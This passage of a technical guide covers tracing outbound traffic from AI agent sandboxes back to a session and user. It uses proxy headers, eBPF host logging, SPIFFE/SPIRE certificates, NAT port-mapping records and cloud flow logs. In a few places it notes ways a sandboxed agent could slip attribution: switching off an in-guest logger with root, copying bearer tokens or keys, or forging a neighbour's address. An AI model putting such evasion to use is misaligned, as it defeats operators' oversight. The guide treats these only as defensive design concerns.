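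The PROXY protocol solves this for TCP connections. The balancer sends a short header before any of the client's bytes. In the text version, the header for sbx-0412 would be:

```
PROXY TCP4 10.30.7.2 10.30.7.1 49822 8080
```

The fields are the protocol, the client's address, the address it connected to, and the two ports, so the proxy can identify both the client and the listener. A binary version has room for extra fields, including ones that operators define, so a balancer could add the sandbox ID.

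The proxy must accept this header only from the balancer. Otherwise, a sandbox that could reach the proxy directly might write its own header and impersonate another sandbox. The header is sent only once per connection, so relying on it attributes some requests to the wrong sandbox if the balancer sends several sandboxes' requests over one shared connection.

HTTP forwarding headers can identify the client of each request. A proxy adds its client's address to X-Forwarded-For or to the newer, standard Forwarded header. Any program can send these headers with an invented address, so the first trusted proxy has to delete any it receives and write its own. For an encrypted site, it has to do this on the CONNECT request.

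A forwarded address may still be ambiguous. Hosts that build a private network for each sandbox often reuse the same address ranges, so 10.30.7.2 can exist on every host in the fleet at once. The forwarding hop should either add the host's name or look up the sandbox ID and forward that instead.

### What the host's kernel can record

A Linux host can log connections without help from the program that makes them by using eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events happen. An eBPF connection logger usually runs when a process asks to connect. It records the process ID, the command name and the control group, which is the set of processes that Linux manages together as one container. The kernel may not have picked a source port yet, so the logger keeps a reference to the socket (the kernel's object for the connection) and fills in the port a moment later.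 When the connection closes, the logger adds the byte counts. It has to attribute the connection to the process it recorded at the start, because an unrelated process may be running when the kernel handles the close.

The control group is more reliable for attribution than the process ID. Linux reuses process IDs, and a child process can inherit a connection its parent opened, but the parent and child normally stay in the same control group. On Kubernetes, the control group's path usually contains the pod's UID, which identifies the pod.

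The Linux kernel tracks current connections in a table used by its firewall and NAT. Each entry contains the connection's addresses and ports before and after any translation on that host, but not the process that opened it. A firewall rule can add a number, called a mark, to the entry based on the interface the connection came from. If the mark is the slot number and the host exports its entries, each exported entry links a translated connection to a slot.

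Cilium, a networking system for Kubernetes built on eBPF, has a component called Hubble that records flows with the names and labels of the pods at each end, so the operator doesn't have to match addresses to pods afterwards. Hubble keeps recent flows in a fixed-size buffer on each node and overwrites the oldest, so operators must export any flows they want to keep longer. Cilium also assigns a numeric identity to each set of labels. Pods with the same labels share that number, so an investigator needs the pod name and time to find a particular pod's flows.

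How much a host can record depends on how the sandbox is isolated:

| Sandbox | What a host's socket record identifies | Where the process details are |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Process, control group and container | On the host |
| gVisor with its own network stack | At most, gVisor's process for that sandbox | In gVisor, which can send its events to a monitor on the host |
| MicroVM | At most, the program that runs the virtual machine | In the guest's kernel |

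With gVisor or a microVM, the agent's program makes its connection through a kernel other than the host's. The host handles only the resulting packets, so it can identify the sandbox by its interface but not the command that made the connection. A logger inside the guest could record the command, but an agent with root access there could switch it off. It is safer to attribute the connection to the sandbox from outside the guest and treat any logged command as extra information.

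Event records also find more than periodic checks do. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a detector that scans Windows computers for unapproved agents by matching each process to the model service it contacts. The researchers ran it on one workstation against 12 synthetic agents, alongside other AI programs and harmless ones, and repeated the test five times. It detected every synthetic agent in most runs, but in a separate test only about one scan in three caught an agent that worked intermittently. The detector also missed short-lived agents and agents inside Windows' built-in Linux virtual machine, where the guest's kernel again hides the process. It was designed to find agents rather than attribute single connections, but a platform that lists open sockets once a minute would have the same problem with a two-second upload.

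When a sandbox connects through a proxy, the host records the proxy as the destination, and only the proxy's log links that connection to the outside site.

#### When someone takes over the host

An attacker with root access to the host can stop the logger, change its output, or send packets from any sandbox's interface, so the operator can't trust anything the host reports after the takeover. The operator often doesn't know when the takeover happened, so some of the earlier records are doubtful too.

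After an attacker takes over a host, the records it had already sent to another machine are safe if the host can't edit them there. Records made by the proxy, the NAT or a network switch still show that traffic came from this host. If the next machine rejects source addresses that don't belong to the host, the attacker can impersonate the host's own sandboxes but not those on other hosts. In that case, an investigator should attribute the traffic to the host and mark the flows as unattributed at the session level, without attributing them to any user.

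### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue an identity

An address no longer identifies a sandbox once its traffic crosses a NAT or load balancer, but a certificate still does wherever its signature can be checked. SPIFFE is a standard for giving running programs such certificates, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIFFE identity is a URI such as spiffe://agents.example.com/sandbox/sbx-0412. Here, agents.example.com is the trust domain, the group of systems that accept the same signing authority.

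SPIRE consists of a central server and a program on each node. SPIRE calls the second one an "agent", which has nothing to do with AI agents, so "node program" is clearer here. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process:

1. The operator registers each identity with the server, along with selectors, the properties a program must have to receive it. A selector can be a user ID, a file path, or a Kubernetes namespace.
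2. The node program starts and proves which machine it is on. This is node attestation. On Amazon's cloud it sends a signed document about the virtual machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon. Elsewhere it can use a key in a security chip, or a join token that works once.
3. The server gives the node program an identity of its own, and sends it only those registrations that it is authorised to serve.
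4. The node program makes a private key for each registered identity. It asks the server to sign the matching certificates, and stores the results.
5. A program on the node asks for its identity through a Unix socket. The node program asks the kernel for the caller's process ID, looks up the properties of that process, and compares them with the selectors.
6. If they match, the caller receives the stored certificate and key.

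The node program identifies the caller using information from the kernel and the container system, so the caller never has to present a password or token. A user ID is a poor selector for sandboxes on one host, because a process with root access in its container may be able to take on another user ID. A container label or pod UID is better, because the platform sets it from outside the container.

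The certificates are short-lived (one hour by default in SPIRE), and the node program renews them automatically. As with a token, expiry stops new connections but doesn't close existing ones.

#### From the certificate to the proxy's log

Mutual TLS requires a certificate from the client as well as the server, whereas ordinary TLS requires only the server's. The client also signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, which lets the proxy verify that the client holds the key without receiving it. A proxy log therefore can't leak the key the way it can leak a token.

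*Workload Authentication Using Mutual TLS* (Salowey and Rosomakho, 2026), a draft standard, requires the receiver to check that the certificate chains to its trust domain's signing authority and contains exactly one workload identifier. The receiver can then log that identifier to connect later actions with the client. It must not let an unprotected HTTP header override the certificate.

Many HTTP programs can't present a certificate to a proxy. An operator can get around this with a relay, which runs on the host outside the sandbox, listens on the sandbox's bridge, and makes the mutual TLS connection to a central proxy. The proxy's log entry might then include:

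```json
{
  "opened": "2026-06-01T09:12:44.318Z",
  "client": "10.50.0.17:40112",
  "peer_id": "spiffe://agents.example.com/sandbox/sbx-0412",
  "cert_serial": "5f029c71",
  "target": "files.example.com:443"
}
```

Hundreds of sandboxes may share the host's client address. The `peer_id` comes from the certificate and identifies a single sandbox, but only if the relay uses a different certificate for each one. If the relay used one certificate for all of them, every entry would identify the relay. Salowey and Rosomakho similarly warn that when any device ends one TLS connection and starts another, the certificate at the far end may represent the device instead of the original program.

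A relay also keeps the private key away from the agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires that the language model have no access to the agent's credentials, so that nobody can trick it into revealing them. This rule is hard to satisfy while the key is inside the sandbox, because an agent that can run any command there can read any file its user account can read.

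MicroVMs need a different arrangement because the host's kernel can't look up a process in the guest. Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* describes putting a node program inside each isolated zone. The hypervisor, the software that runs the zones, confirms the program's identity to the server. Edera notes that this requires many more node programs than the usual one per machine.

### When every sandbox has the same identity

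A workload identity can be cryptographically perfect and still useless for attribution. Rosomakho and Salowey (2026), in *Workload Identifier*, let one identifier stand for a single running instance or for a whole service with many instances, and leave the choice to whoever issues it. On Kubernetes, operators commonly build the identity from the namespace and the service account, the named account that a pod runs under. For a sandbox platform that might give:

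```
spiffe://agents.example.com/ns/agents/sa/sandbox-runner
```

If the platform starts every sandbox from one template, they all have the same workload identity. The proxy's log would then show that each connection came from an authenticated sandbox, but not which one. The certificate's serial number doesn't help much either, because SPIRE's node program stores one certificate for each registration. Two sandboxes on the same node that match the same registration therefore receive the same certificate and key.

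The usual Kubernetes practice is to give all copies of a service the same identity. This suits a payment service, whose copies all need the same access to the same database. Sandboxes also run the same software, but they work for different users, so an operator who gives them a shared identity can't use it to tell them apart. Salowey and Rosomakho prohibit sharing private keys between unrelated instances, and sandboxes working for different customers seem unrelated.

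The remedy is to register each sandbox separately:

```
SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://agents.example.com/sandbox/sbx-0412
Parent:     spiffe://agents.example.com/host/host-17
Selector:   docker:label:sandbox_id:sbx-0412
Lifetime:   600 seconds
```

The parent is the node program on host-17, so no other host can obtain this identity. The label is on the container that holds the key, which is either the sandbox's own container or its relay's. When the sandbox stops, the control service deletes the registration.

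The number after "sbx-" must never be reused. An identity based on the slot, such as /slot/7, would pass from one sandbox to the next and cause the same problems as reused addresses. Rosomakho and Salowey warn that reassigned identifiers can confuse audit trails, and tell those who read them to treat unexpected reuse with suspicion. They also advise against putting sensitive details in names that outsiders might read, which is a reason to leave out the customer's name. The session register should record which session and user sbx-0412 belongs to.

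The daily count that exposes a shared proxy token works here too, with `peer_id` in place of the token ID. The count is worth running before an incident, because nobody can add the missing detail to old log entries.

### What the IETF has settled

The drafts on workload identifiers and mutual TLS come from WIMSE, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group on workload identity. None of the group's main drafts was a finished standard in late October 2026. Salowey and Rosomakho's reference list gives the latest versions of most of them, and the minutes of the July 2026 IETF meeting show how far each had progressed. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) describes what container and cloud platforms already do.

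| Draft | Latest version | State |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identifier | 23 October 2026 | Authors asked in July for last call, the group's final review |
| Certificates and tokens | 2 July 2026 | In last call in July |
| Mutual TLS | 24 October 2026 | Close to last call in July |
| Proof tokens | 27 August 2026 | Open issues remained in July |
| Signed HTTP requests | 20 October 2026 | Chairs planned a last call in July |
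| Architecture | 6 July 2026 | Authors asked for more reviewers in July |
| Current practices | 11 August 2026 | Past the group, in review by an IETF area director in July |
| Agent authentication | Adopted by 9 September 2026 | Early group draft under a new name, AIMS |

Operators can already use SPIFFE, which is widely deployed, and Kasselman and colleagues accept a SPIFFE ID as the identifier for an agent.

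Their draft treats an AI agent as a workload and requires exactly one identifier for each agent. It also requires an audit record that includes the agent's identifier, the user it acted for, the resource, the time, and an ID that connects related events. An operator who logged all of that could trace a request to a user with little further investigation. But the draft covers access decisions, and a raw connection to an unknown site may never involve one, so the host and proxy records are still necessary.

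Not everyone at the July meeting agreed that an agent is a workload. One participant opposed adopting the draft at that stage because it mixed up definitions, and another asked whether the two could be kept separate. The distinction matters for attribution because a workload is a piece of running software, while people often use "agent" for something that persists across many runs. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft by an engineer at Anthropic, describes agents that customers create for a channel or a code repository and keep for weeks or months. It proposes giving each agent a permanent identifier that is never reassigned. This would be much better than the practice Carleton reports, in which all of a customer's agents share one credential, but the identifier would still cover every session the agent ran during those months.

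Karthik Rampalli told the July meeting that subagents often act with the main agent's credentials, so every request seems to come from the main agent. Rampalli's draft, PEDIGREE, would record each handover. The platform can already distinguish subagents' traffic by interface if they have separate sandboxes, but if they share one, neither the interface nor a per-sandbox certificate will separate them.

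### Choosing between them

| Method | What an agent could copy | What a stolen host reveals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | The token, which works elsewhere unless the proxy ties it to an interface | Tokens of the sandboxes on that host | Low; ordinary HTTP programs can send it |
| Interface or listener | Nothing | No secrets, but the thief can send traffic as any sandbox on that host | Low to moderate; network setup for each sandbox and a history of addresses |
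| Host records | Nothing | Past connections stored there, which the thief can also alter | Moderate; privileged software on each host, and storage |
| Workload identity, key outside the sandbox | Nothing | Keys for the identities registered to that host | High; a signing service, node programs and relays |
| Workload identity, key inside the sandbox | The key and certificate, which work until they expire | The same | High, but without relays |

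SPIFFE also issues identities as signed tokens. Kasselman and colleagues class one kind, the JWT-SVID, as a bearer credential, so an agent that copies one gains as much as it would from copying any other bearer token.

Workload identity takes more work to run as the number of sandboxes grows. If each of DeepSeek's 380,000 sandboxes had its own certificate and renewed it every 30 minutes, the server would have to sign about 211 certificates a second, even if no sandbox started or stopped. Sandboxes that last a minute make this worse, because each needs its own registration, which the node program has to receive before the agent can use the network.

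One interface and one listener per sandbox is the best starting point for a platform whose proxy runs on the same host as its sandboxes. This setup gives the agent nothing to steal, it works for programs that ignore proxy settings, and the operator probably needs the firewall anyway. Most of the effort goes into keeping an accurate history of which sandbox had which interface.

Workload identity becomes worth the effort when sandboxes on many hosts, or in several clouds, use one central proxy. Addresses may overlap or change on the way to the proxy, but a certificate for sbx-0412 still identifies that sandbox. Workload identity also suits an operator who already runs SPIRE and only needs to register each sandbox. A small platform on a single host would gain little from it.

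Bearer tokens remain useful where the operator controls neither the network nor the host, for example when sandboxes from an outside provider must reach the operator's proxy over the internet. Giving each session its own token also makes it possible to distinguish successive sessions in the same sandbox, which an interface or address can't do by itself.

Host records are worth keeping alongside any of these because they include traffic that never reached the proxy. A logger can show, for example, that sbx-0412 opened a database connection at 09:14 for which the proxy has no entry, though it doesn't authenticate anything or stop connections. An eBPF logger can drop events under heavy load, so the operator should also record how many were lost. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether a connection missing from the log never happened or was dropped by the logger.

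## Tracing a public address and port back through NAT

An outside site that complains about an agent can report only a public address, a port and a time, not a proxy token or certificate. The operator must map these to an internal address using the NAT's logs or its port-assignment rule. If a proxy sits behind the NAT, the internal address is the proxy's, and the operator must continue the search in the proxy log.

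### What a translation record contains

In the standards, a mapping is the NAT's stored pairing of an internal address and port with a public address and port. To undo the translation weeks later, an operator needs the protocol, the internal address and port, the public address and port, and the times when the mapping began and ended.

The protocol matters because TCP and UDP number their ports separately, so TCP port 41873 and UDP port 41873 can belong to different sandboxes at the same time. An operator can find the sandbox without the internal port, but needs that port to match the connection to the host's flow record and, if the host logged the process that opened the connection, to that process.

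Most guidance on these records comes from internet providers. *Common Requirements for Carrier-Grade NATs (CGNs)* (RFC 6888; Perreault, Yamagata and colleagues, 2013) lists the values a NAT would need to log for each new mapping: protocol, subscriber identifier, public address, public port and timestamp. The list is informational, not a requirement, and omits the internal port and the end time. An operator can partly make up for the missing end time by taking the last mapping created on the public port before the complaint. But if the relevant creation record is missing, this search returns an older mapping and identifies the wrong sandbox.

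The subscriber identifier has to be unique. An internal address is usually enough, but Perreault and colleagues describe networks in which many customers have the same internal address and can be told apart only by the tunnel their traffic arrives through. Records from sandbox hosts with overlapping private ranges need to include the host's name for the same reason.

Several of the document's requirements affect attribution:

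| Requirement in RFC 6888 | Effect on attribution |
|---|---|
| By default, an internal address always uses the same public address | A sandbox's traffic all comes from one public address, even if the NAT has several |
| The NAT must support a limit on ports per subscriber | The operator can stop one sandbox from using up everyone's ports |
| A released port should stay unused for 120 seconds, with exceptions | A late packet, or a complaint whose time is slightly off, does not land on the port's next holder |
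| When ports run out, the NAT must drop the new packet and keep existing mappings | The failed attempt makes no outside connection, so there is nothing to attribute |
| The NAT should not log destinations without an administrative reason | The record can't confirm that the sandbox contacted the site that complained |
| Port assignment should waste few ports, keep logs small and make ports hard to guess | No method does well on all of these, so the operator has to choose |

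A NAT may skip the 120-second wait before reusing a port if the port belongs permanently to one internal address, because a late packet would still reach the right customer. That reasoning fails on a sandbox platform, where a new sandbox working for a different user may have taken over the same address a second earlier. The operator should delete a slot's remaining mappings when its sandbox stops, and preferably leave the slot empty for two minutes. With 30-minute sessions, the pause reduces capacity by about 6%.

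Sivakumar and Penno (2017), in *IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Information Elements for Logging NAT Events*, turned the list into a standard format, RFC 8158, so that one collector can read logs from different makers' equipment. Each field has a number. Juniper Networks, which makes routers, documents NAT logs with fields 225 and 227, the translated address and port. For the complaint about port 41873, the mandatory fields might contain these invented values:

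| Field | Number | When the mapping begins | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| timeStamp | 323 | 14:03:06.912 | 14:03:39.377 |
| natEvent | 230 | 4 (session create) | 5 (session delete) |
| protocolIdentifier | 4 | 6 (TCP) | 6 |
| sourceIPv4Address | 8 | 10.20.0.160 | 10.20.0.160 |
| sourceTransportPort | 7 | 50122 | 50122 |
| postNATSourceIPv4Address | 225 | 203.0.113.10 | 203.0.113.10 |
| postNAPTSourceTransportPort | 227 | 41873 | 41873 |

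The end time is when the NAT deleted the mapping, which can be long after the last packet. Microsoft says an idle TCP connection on Azure keeps its port until a timeout that the customer sets between 4 and 120 minutes. A sandbox can therefore stop while its mapping still exists.

Operators setting up these logs should follow the templates in RFC 8158 rather than its printed sample. The sample omits the protocol, which the template makes mandatory, and uses an event number that the RFC marks as historic. The RFC also defines a shorter "binding" event in which the protocol and ports are optional. Without the ports, a binding record can't be used to trace a shared public address and port to an internal host. Operators with overlapping private ranges should also turn on the optional fields that identify the NAT device and the internal network.

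### One record per connection, per block, or none

The obvious method is to log every connection. In RFC 7422, a document on deterministic mapping, Donley and colleagues estimated the storage and bandwidth an internet provider would need to do this. A log message took about 150 bytes in their laboratory tests, and several US operators reported an average of about 33,000 connections per household per day, which comes to about 5 MB a day for each household. A provider with a million customers would collect about 150 terabytes a month, or 1.8 petabytes a year, though compression commonly shrinks logs to a half or a third of their size. Sending the logs to storage would take about 23 megabits a second for every 50,000 customers, and the provider would have to search all the logs for each abuse report. These figures are rough, because Donley and colleagues knew of no definitive study of connection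 rates, and they date from 2014.

A NAT can instead assign ports in blocks, writing one record when it assigns a block to an internal address and another when it releases the block. Sivakumar and Penno's record for these events contains the internal address, the public address and the first port. Their text also requires the last port, but their table marks it as optional, so an operator should check that the equipment sends it.

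The method in RFC 7422 uses a formula to fix which ports each internal address gets. The operator can run the formula backwards, from public address and port to internal address, without searching a log. The operator must keep the configuration: the internal and public address ranges, the reserved ports, the size of any overflow pool, the maximum ports per user and the choice of formula. RFC 7422 requires a record whenever one of these changes and recommends also logging them once a day.

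| | Per connection | Per block | Fixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the NAT writes | A record for each mapping | A record for each block assigned or released | The configuration |
| What a lookup finds | One connection of one sandbox | The internal address that held the block at that time | One internal address |
| Effect of a lost record | One connection is hard to trace | Every connection in that block is hard to trace | None, if the configuration survives elsewhere |
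| Use of ports | Any free port | Some ports idle | Some ports idle |

Neither a block nor a formula gives the internal port. An investigator can still identify the sandbox, but has to match the destination and time against the host's records to find the particular connection.

### Port 41873

The operator in the running example has 252 slots behind one public address and uses a fixed formula. Ports 0 to 1023 are reserved, which leaves 1024 to 65535, or 64,512 ports. Divided among 252 slots, that is exactly 256 each. Slot 0 has ports 1024 to 1279, slot 1 has 1280 to 1535, and so on. To go from a port to a slot, the operator subtracts 1024, divides by 256 and rounds down:

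```
slot        = floor((41873 - 1024) / 256)
            = floor(159.57)
            = 159

first port  = 1024 + 159 * 256 = 41728
last port   = 41728 + 255      = 41983
address     = 10.20.0.(159 + 1) = 10.20.0.160
```

Port 41873 lies between 41728 and 41983, so the connection came from slot 159, whose internal address is 10.20.0.160. On a Linux machine acting as the NAT, the firewall rule that enforces this for TCP could be:

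```
ip saddr 10.20.0.160 meta l4proto tcp snat to 203.0.113.10:41728-41983
```

The operator needs one such rule for each slot, and a matching one for UDP. Traffic must also pass a source-address check at each sandbox's interface before it reaches these rules. Otherwise a sandbox that forges its neighbour's address also gets its neighbour's ports.

This step uses the time of the complaint only to establish which configuration was in force. Suppose the operator had reduced each block to 192 ports on the previous day to make room for an overflow pool. Port 41873 would then belong to slot 212, since (41873 − 1024) / 192 is 212.76. An investigator using the old configuration would do the arithmetic correctly but get slot 159 and implicate the wrong user. Donley and colleagues suggest that the NAT let administrators test the formula in both directions. After each change, an operator can also open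 a connection from a known slot to its own server and compare the port that arrives with the calculated block.

Slot 159 may have held dozens of sandboxes that day, so the operator still has to check the session register to see which one was there at 14:03:07.

### How much each method writes

Suppose each of the 252 slots is always busy, each sandbox opens 2,000 connections an hour, sessions last 30 minutes, and a record takes 150 bytes. The platform then makes about 12.1 million connections and runs 12,096 sessions a day. A session opens 1,000 connections on average, so keeping one record per connection takes 1,000 times as much space as keeping one block record per session. The table also applies the same assumptions to 380,000 sandboxes, the number DeepSeek's platform hosts.

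| Method | Records a day, 252 slots | Volume a day, 252 slots | Volume a day, 380,000 sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per connection | 12,096,000 | 1.8 GB | 2.7 TB |
| Per block | 12,096 | 1.8 MB | 2.7 GB |
| Fixed formula | 1, plus changes | Under 1 KB | Under 1 KB for each NAT |

Also logging the end of each mapping or block doubles the per-connection and per-block figures. A binary format makes them much smaller. The mandatory fields for a connection in RFC 8158 total 176 bits, or 22 bytes, so 12.1 million creation records would take about 266 MB, plus overhead.

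At 252 slots, log volume is a poor reason to give up per-connection records, since ninety days of them at 150 bytes each would fit on an ordinary laptop's disk. A small operator does best with both a fixed formula, which gives a quick and dependable answer, and connection records, which give the internal port and the times. At hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, port blocks or a formula become hard to avoid.

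Operators may still turn the records off to save money. GitLab's *Consider disabling non-error logging* proposes working out what it costs to log successful connections at the company's NAT, then logging only errors. Engineers need the error logs to fix faults, but the success logs are more useful for attribution, because a connection that failed at the NAT never reached anyone who could complain.

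### Running out of ports

A block of 256 ports is small compared with the 4,032 ports each customer gets in Donley and colleagues' worked example, where 14 customers share one address. They consider the method suited to roughly ten customers per address rather than a thousand, and the running example has 252 slots on one address. At Blaxel's ratio of about two ports per sandbox, fixed blocks would be unworkable.

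An agent is most likely to use up its block of 256 ports when it installs packages. At 2,000 connections an hour, a sandbox opens only about 67 in two minutes. But a script that fetches 600 packages from one registry, with a new connection for each, may open them all within a minute. If the NAT holds each port for two minutes after the connection closes, downloads start to fail after the 256th. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot connectivity issues when I use a NAT gateway* lists port-allocation errors as a cause of timeouts and dropped connections. An agent that sees a timeout will probably retry, which makes the shortage worse.

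With a shared pool, the same script could use up ports that other sandboxes need. Blocks limit the shortage to the sandbox that caused it. Perreault and colleagues require NATs to support per-subscriber limits partly for this reason.

The simplest remedy is to add addresses. With four public addresses, 63 slots share each one and every slot gets 1,024 ports. The operator can also keep a local copy of popular packages, so that most installations don't go through the NAT. Or the NAT can keep an overflow pool for sandboxes that exhaust their own block, as Donley and colleagues propose. The formula does not cover the pool, so the NAT has to log each block it assigns from it. In the 192-port configuration above, ports 49408 to 65535 would form the pool, and the operator would have to search the log to trace a complaint about any of them.

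### Ports that outsiders can predict

Some network attacks, such as injecting a forged reply into a connection, depend on guessing which port the connection uses. An attacker who knows a slot's block has 256 ports to try instead of 64,512. Donley and colleagues recommend that the NAT choose ports at random within the block, but this still leaves the attacker at most 256 ports to try.

Fixed blocks also let a site that agents visit infer that connections from ports 41730, 41801 and 41960 of the same address came from one slot. This singles out a household on a home connection. On a sandbox platform, successive users occupy the same slot, so the site may treat several unrelated users as one visitor, and perhaps block the port range because of something an earlier session did.

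RFC 7422 allows a formula based on a secret key, which scatters each slot's ports across the whole range so that outsiders can't easily group them. The operator needs the same key to trace a port back to its slot, so it has to keep each old key for as long as complaints may arrive.

### Whether to log destinations

Perreault and colleagues advise against logging destinations for privacy reasons, since a provider's translation log would become a history of the sites each household visited. Sivakumar and Penno repeat the advice and add that logging destinations makes each record longer and creates a separate record for each destination a user contacts. Both documents allow exceptions. Perreault and colleagues mention outside servers that don't log source ports, where the destination may be the only other clue to which user connected.

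The privacy argument is weaker for agents than for households, because an operator who runs an egress proxy already logs the destinations there. It still applies, though, since the list of sites an agent visits while researching an illness or a lawsuit for someone reveals a good deal about that person.

Tracing a connection through some NATs requires knowing its destination, because the same public port can serve connections to different destinations at the same time. Microsoft explains that Azure works this way. For example, slot 12 might be connected to a code-hosting site and slot 159 to a data service, both from 203.0.113.10, port 41873, at 14:03:07. The public address, port and time match both sandboxes, and only the destination distinguishes them. Amazon's NAT gateway appears to work the same way, since AWS's *Amazon increases NAT Gateway’s capacity to support concurrent connections*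 (2023) gives a limit of 55,000 simultaneous connections per address to each unique destination, not in total. Linux also allows a port to serve several destinations.

Port blocks avoid this ambiguity because no two slots share a port, so operators who use them can follow the standards' advice and leave destinations out of the translation log. With a shared pool, operators should log destinations, restrict who can read them and delete them on a fixed schedule.

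Even with port blocks, the operator can check the result against the destination address, which the complaining site can supply, if another log records destinations. If the arithmetic gives slot 159 but complete flow records from the host show no connection from 10.20.0.160 to that site, then the configuration, the time or the complaint is wrong, and the operator should not name a user yet.

### What cloud services and Linux record

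Many operators rent their NAT from a cloud provider and can't choose how it assigns ports or what it logs.

Google Cloud's NAT logs come closest to a full translation record. A sample entry in Google Cloud's *Logs and metrics* shows port 45047 at 10.0.0.1 becoming port 34889 at 203.0.113.17, along with the destination, protocol and virtual machine name. The service logs the start of a connection but not its end, and covers only TCP and UDP. Each virtual machine can produce only 50 to 100 entries per second per virtual processor, so many sandboxes installing packages at once on one host may exceed the limit. Google Cloud warns that entries can be missing even below the limit and that a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing happened.

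In *CloudNAT connection logging doesn't show post-NAT outgoing port number?*, a user called jogu posted a log entry from February 2024 with a translated port of 900, although the destination machine had received the connection from a different port. The replies didn't explain the mismatch. This is only one report, and Google may have since fixed the cause, but an operator can check for the problem in a few minutes by comparing a log entry with the source port recorded by a test server.

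On Amazon's cloud, the logs include the translated port but don't link it to the original one. AWS's *Flow log record examples* shows a connection through a NAT gateway as separate lines, one from the sandbox's machine to the gateway and another from the gateway to the outside site. The samples omit ports, but the source port on the outgoing line should be the translated one. AWS's *Flow log records* lists a field for the original source address but none for the original source port, and on the outgoing line that field contains the gateway's own address. The operator therefore has to pair the lines by destination, time and volume, but a record can cover up to ten minutes of traffic, and its start and end times can be off by up to 60 seconds. If two sandboxes download the same file from the same registry in the same minute, the operator can't tell them apart using these records.

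For a gateway in a single zone, the log line for outgoing traffic contains the gateway's private address, not its public one, so the operator needs a table that maps private addresses to public ones. The newer regional gateway logs the public address directly. Logs for both types can be missing records when the logging service is overloaded, though AWS marks the gaps.

*Unlock outbound traffic insights with Azure StandardV2 NAT Gateway flow logs* (cozhang, Microsoft, 2026) describes the flow logs that Azure's newer NAT gateway has had since early 2026. They record the source address, the gateway's address and the destination address. Microsoft's list of columns has packet and byte counts but no source, translated or destination port. A separate log of virtual-network traffic includes the virtual machine's own source port, but not the port the outside site received. An operator on Azure can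 therefore list the machines that contacted the complaining site at about the right time. That may be enough if there was only one, but the port in the complaint can't help distinguish between several.

A Linux machine that performs the translation itself can record everything. The `conntrack` program can print an event for each new entry in the kernel's connection table. For the running example it might be:

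```
[NEW] tcp 6 120 SYN_SENT
  src=10.20.0.160 dst=192.0.2.50 sport=50122 dport=443 [UNREPLIED]
  src=192.0.2.50 dst=203.0.113.10 sport=443 dport=41873
```

The last line describes the reply, which the outside site will send to the public address, so the `dport` at the end is the translated port. Linux doesn't keep these events by default, so the operator has to run a program that stores them. That program can miss events if they arrive faster than it reads them.

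| NAT | Translated port | Linked to the internal port | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Yes | Yes | No end time; entries can be missing |
| Amazon's cloud | Yes, on the outgoing line | No | Imprecise times; similar connections are indistinguishable |
| Azure | No | No | Addresses only; no failed connections |
| Linux | Yes | Yes | Nothing stored unless the operator arranges it |

All four record what reached the NAT. If a virtual machine translates its sandboxes' addresses first, Google Cloud's entry identifies only that machine, and the operator needs a Linux record from it to trace the flow to a sandbox. An operator on Azure or Amazon's cloud who expects complaints could replace the managed NAT service with Linux machines, but would then have to maintain them. A less drastic option is to send all traffic through a proxy that has its own public address and logs its outgoing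 port.

### A public IPv6 address for each sandbox

An operator can avoid NAT by giving each sandbox its own public IPv6 address, as the Nexus system can do for an agent. Each sandbox then has the full range of ports to itself. Flow records are also simpler, since on Amazon's cloud the source field for outgoing IPv6 traffic holds the interface's own address. Donley and colleagues call IPv6 the preferred solution and present their port formula as a stopgap for IPv4.

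The operator can also use IPv6 to give each session an address that is never reused. A standard IPv6 network, called a /64, has about 18 billion billion addresses, so a platform that starts 12,096 sessions a day would not run out. The source-address check at each interface has to cover IPv6 too, or a sandbox could pick an unused address and send traffic that can't be attributed to its session.

Outside sites often respond to abuse by blocking the whole /64, so sandboxes that share one may still be blocked for each other's behaviour. Giving each session its own /64 avoids this but uses up address space faster. A /48, a common allocation for an organisation, contains 65,536 /64s, which would last the example platform about five days. After that the operator would have to reuse them, and complaints would again have to include a time as well as an address.

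IPv6 doesn't make attribution easier if the traffic goes through a shared gateway. Azure's newer NAT gateway accepts up to 16 public IPv6 addresses, according to Microsoft, so hundreds of sandboxes behind it would still share them. The sandboxes need a direct route. They also need a firewall that blocks connections from outside, because a public address makes a sandbox reachable.

The larger obstacle is that some sites still have only IPv4. In October 2014, about 5.2% of the top million websites were available over IPv6 (Donley et al.). That share has grown a great deal since, but an agent that installs packages and browses freely will still encounter IPv4-only sites. An IPv6-only sandbox can reach them through NAT64, which translates between the two versions and again puts many sandboxes behind a few IPv4 addresses. RFC 8158 has a separate record for NAT64 translations, with the sandbox's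 IPv6 address on the internal side. An operator using NAT64 can attribute complaints about IPv6 traffic by address alone, but needs translation records or port blocks for complaints from IPv4 sites.

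## Recording which session, task and user a sandbox was serving

Port 41873 led to slot 159 and the internal address 10.20.0.160, but neither identifies the user whose work was running there at 14:03:07. To find the user, the operator needs a session register filled in while the sessions ran. Many organisations have no dependable equivalent. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Surapani and colleagues also describe an "attribution gap", which includes requests with a valid credential but no traceable human task. They consider such a request more dangerous than one with no credential because it looks legitimate.

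### The fields and who writes them

The register should have one row for each period in which one session used one sandbox. A sandbox that serves three sessions then has three rows, and so does a session that uses three sandboxes.

| Field | Component that writes it | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox ID | Control service | Never reused |
| Internal address, host and slot | The host's network software | It assigns and releases the address |
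| Credential ID | Control service | The ID of the token or key, not the secret itself |
| Session | Control service | One for each agent run, including each subagent with its own transcript |
| Parent session | Control service | Taken from the credential of the session that asked for the new one |
| Task | Job queue or web front end | An ID; the text of the request stays elsewhere |
| User | Login service | The person or organisation that authenticated |
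| Model version | The gateway that forwards calls to the model | Taken from the model service's reply |
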